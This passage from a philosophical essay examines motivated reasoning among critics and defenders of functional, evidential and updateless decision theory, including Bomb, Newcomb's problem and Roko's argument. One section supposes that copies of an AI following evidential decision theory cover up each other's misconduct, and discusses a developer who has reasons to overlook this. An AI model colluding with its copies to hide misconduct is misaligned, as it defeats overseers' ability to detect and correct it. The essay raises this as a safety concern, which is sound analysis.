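MacAskill's objection to FDT does fairly well on these questions. The original case doesn't specify what the simulation sees, so the critic needs the repaired version to show that FDT recommends Left. But the objection is about whether FDT is true, since MacAskill treats what to code into an AI as a separate question, and he bases it on a stated principle, Guaranteed Payoffs.

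CDT and EDT satisfy that principle, so it doesn't count against them. A critic who says only that a correct theory would never recommend anything crazy is using a looser standard, which would also count against CDT and EDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* tries to address this problem by calling FDT's recommendation of Left far more implausible than the worst recommendations of the other two. Readers have to make that comparison for themselves, and the horror of burning may distort their judgment.

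MacAskill published the principle and the case together, so readers can't tell which he thought of first. But the principle is the simplest form of the dominance reasoning that two-boxers had used for decades, so probably no one invented it to defeat FDT.

FDT tells the rescued hitchhiker to pay her driver for the same reason that it recommends Left. Anyone who welcomes the first recommendation but treats the second as a refutation needs to explain the difference. This is a problem for some critics but not for MacAskill, who treats the two cases alike. He holds that it is good to be the sort of person who pays, but that paying is not the rational act.

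The wording of an objection can also favour one side. Bentham's Bulldog describes FDT as telling people to set themselves on fire "for no benefit", and reports that FDT's supporters find this loaded, but replies that it is accurate because someone who can see the bomb knows that taking Left will bring her nothing. But using the phrase assumes the critic's view that her choice should be judged from after she sees the bomb rather than before. The version with a $1,000 fine avoids both the loaded phrase and the fire.

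### The argument about a future AI's threats

Suppose someone hears Roko's argument and decides that any theory that leads to its conclusion must be false. Being unable to say where the argument goes wrong doesn't by itself make her biased. Many people reject a clever proof of God's existence without finding the flaw, because they think a hidden mistake is more likely than a successful proof.

It is a mistake to reject updateless decision theory (UDT) just because an argument that relies on it implies that a future AI could successfully threaten people today. The argument also needs premises about the AI's goals and about how well people today can predict it. Suppose someone gives UDT a probability of 0.5, and gives 0.001 to the independent claim that she can predict a future AI well enough for its threats to work. If she becomes certain that these are not both true, her probability for UDT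 should fall only to 0.4997, because she already thought the prediction claim was almost certainly false.

Someone who rejects an argument for a threatening conclusion could check whether fear is influencing her by imagining that the same steps led to a pleasant conclusion, such as that a future AI will reward everyone who has thought about it. If she would find this equally far-fetched, her rejection probably doesn't depend on fear.

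Fear could also make someone believe Roko's argument. In Rigoli's model, a frightened person may come to believe a threat because ignoring a real one would be far worse for her than heeding an empty one. So a person who takes the argument seriously may be engaging in motivated reasoning just as much as one who dismisses it.

### A developer who calls a theory unsafe

An AI developer might argue that EDT is false because copies of an AI that followed it would cover up each other's misconduct. This is a reason not to design an AI to follow EDT, but it isn't evidence that EDT is false.

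Confusing the two can cause practical problems. A language model may learn to reason evidentially whether or not its developer thinks EDT is correct, and a developer who has dismissed the theory as false may not think to check whether the model reasons this way.

She should also hold the alternative to the same standard. If she rejects EDT as unsafe and chooses CDT, she still has to protect her AI from the seller with two boxes. And she should decide what counts as unsafe before she tests a model, since afterwards she will know which definition suits her company.

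Her company's interests may also favour the reassuring answer. If its models already cooperate with their copies, and retraining them would be expensive, she has a motive to find this cooperation harmless. She should then examine the reassuring arguments as carefully as the alarming ones.

### Bias among a theory's defenders

A defender can protect a theory by declaring every awkward case unfair. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to anyone who would take only one. FDT's supporters would call this unfair, but Bentham's Bulldog answers that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also makes a person's payout depend on her choice in a decision problem.

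The parallel isn't exact. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, only the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand may affect the outcome. Newcomb's problem meets this definition because its predictor responds to that behaviour, but Bentham's Bulldog's example doesn't, because its predictor responds to the agent's choice in a different dilemma. The definition came years before the example, so it wasn't invented to dismiss that example. Yudkowsky and Soares have a weaker defence for setting aside the game against a copy of their imaginary agent Fiona, because that game seems to meet their definition. But they described the game themselves, and people determined to protect their theory would more likely have left it out.

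Demski anticipated a similar charge in a comment on MacAskill's critique, admitting that the reply to Bomb might sound like an "unprincipled rejection" of the problem. Demski therefore proposed the rule that a case must specify how agents come to be in it. The rule does well on the third question, because Newcomb's problem and the other cases that make FDT look good can also meet it. But Bomb meets it too, so the rule doesn't justify ignoring Bomb.

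Defenders may also attribute disagreement to misunderstanding, as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* does in its title. This is reasonable when they can identify the misunderstanding. But if they treat continued disagreement as proof of confusion, no verdict could count against their theory.

Rewording a recommendation can also reduce resistance to it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* openly aims to make that theory's recommendations more acceptable to people who find them absurd. New wording doesn't add support for a recommendation, but someone could accept commitment theory without bias because it claims less than FDT.

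Some people take pride in "biting the bullet", or accepting a shocking conclusion instead of giving up the theory that implies it. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is more likely when a belief is central to someone's identity. A person who thinks of herself as following arguments wherever they lead may find it harder to give up FDT than to accept its implication that she should burn.

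Rigoli's model can represent this as a bonus for sticking to a belief. Suppose a blogger who has defended FDT for years now unconsciously gives it a probability of 0.4. With Rigoli's illustrative values, being right is worth 5 and being wrong is worth 2:

- Keep FDT: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2
- Give up FDT: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8

Without a bonus for keeping the belief, she would give it up. If avoiding a public change of mind is worth 1 to her, keeping the belief is worth 4.2, so she keeps it. She could ask herself whether she would accept an equally well-supported conclusion that made her look ordinary.

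Critics also have social motives. Bentham's Bulldog jokes that academic philosophers would think anyone who adopted FDT was silly, and that adopting it would spoil the fun of arguing with its supporters.

### What an accusation of bias can do

A biased person can give a sound argument. The tobacco companies that blamed cancer on a genetic disposition had an obvious motive, which was a good reason to check their claim carefully. But showing that the claim was wrong took evidence about smoking and disease. Likewise, anyone who can follow MacAskill's argument can assess its premises without knowing what he hoped to find.

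A reader of an essay by Bentham's Bulldog supported LessWrong's approach to decision theory but conceded that Bomb is a hard case. The reader still complained of a "missing mood" in criticism of that approach, and wanted critics to admit that the ideas are interesting even if they can't accept them. This may be good advice about how to learn from opponents, but a complaint about a critic's attitude doesn't answer the critic's objection.

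Bias is also hard to establish. People often want their existing beliefs to be true, so desire and prior belief tend to produce the same behaviour. Psychologists call this the observational equivalence problem. A causal theorist who examines arguments for FDT more sceptically than arguments for CDT may want FDT to be false, or she may think it is probably false and therefore expect to find a mistake, which can be reasonable. In the 2024 study, researchers asked participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and found that both belief and support influenced how participants rated the evidence. Researchers could ask decision theorists similar questions.

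Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT's supporters need to explain why nearly every expert rejects it. They might answer that philosophers have built careers on the older theories. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that even scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusions they want. But people on LessWrong have also invested years in their own theories, and Kahan warns that motivated reasoning can lead us to notice it only in those who disagree with us. Schwarz treats the reasons why FDT has had little success in academic philosophy as separate from the reasons for thinking it wrong.

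An accusation of bias matters most when a listener has to rely on the critic's word, such as a report that Left seems wrong after careful thought, or on the critic's choice of which cases to mention. Suppose such a report lowered her credence in FDT from one half to one third, and she then learns that the critic would have disliked whatever FDT recommended. The report is no longer evidence against FDT, so she should return to one half. She has no reason to go higher, because a critic's bias against a theory is not evidence that the theory is true.
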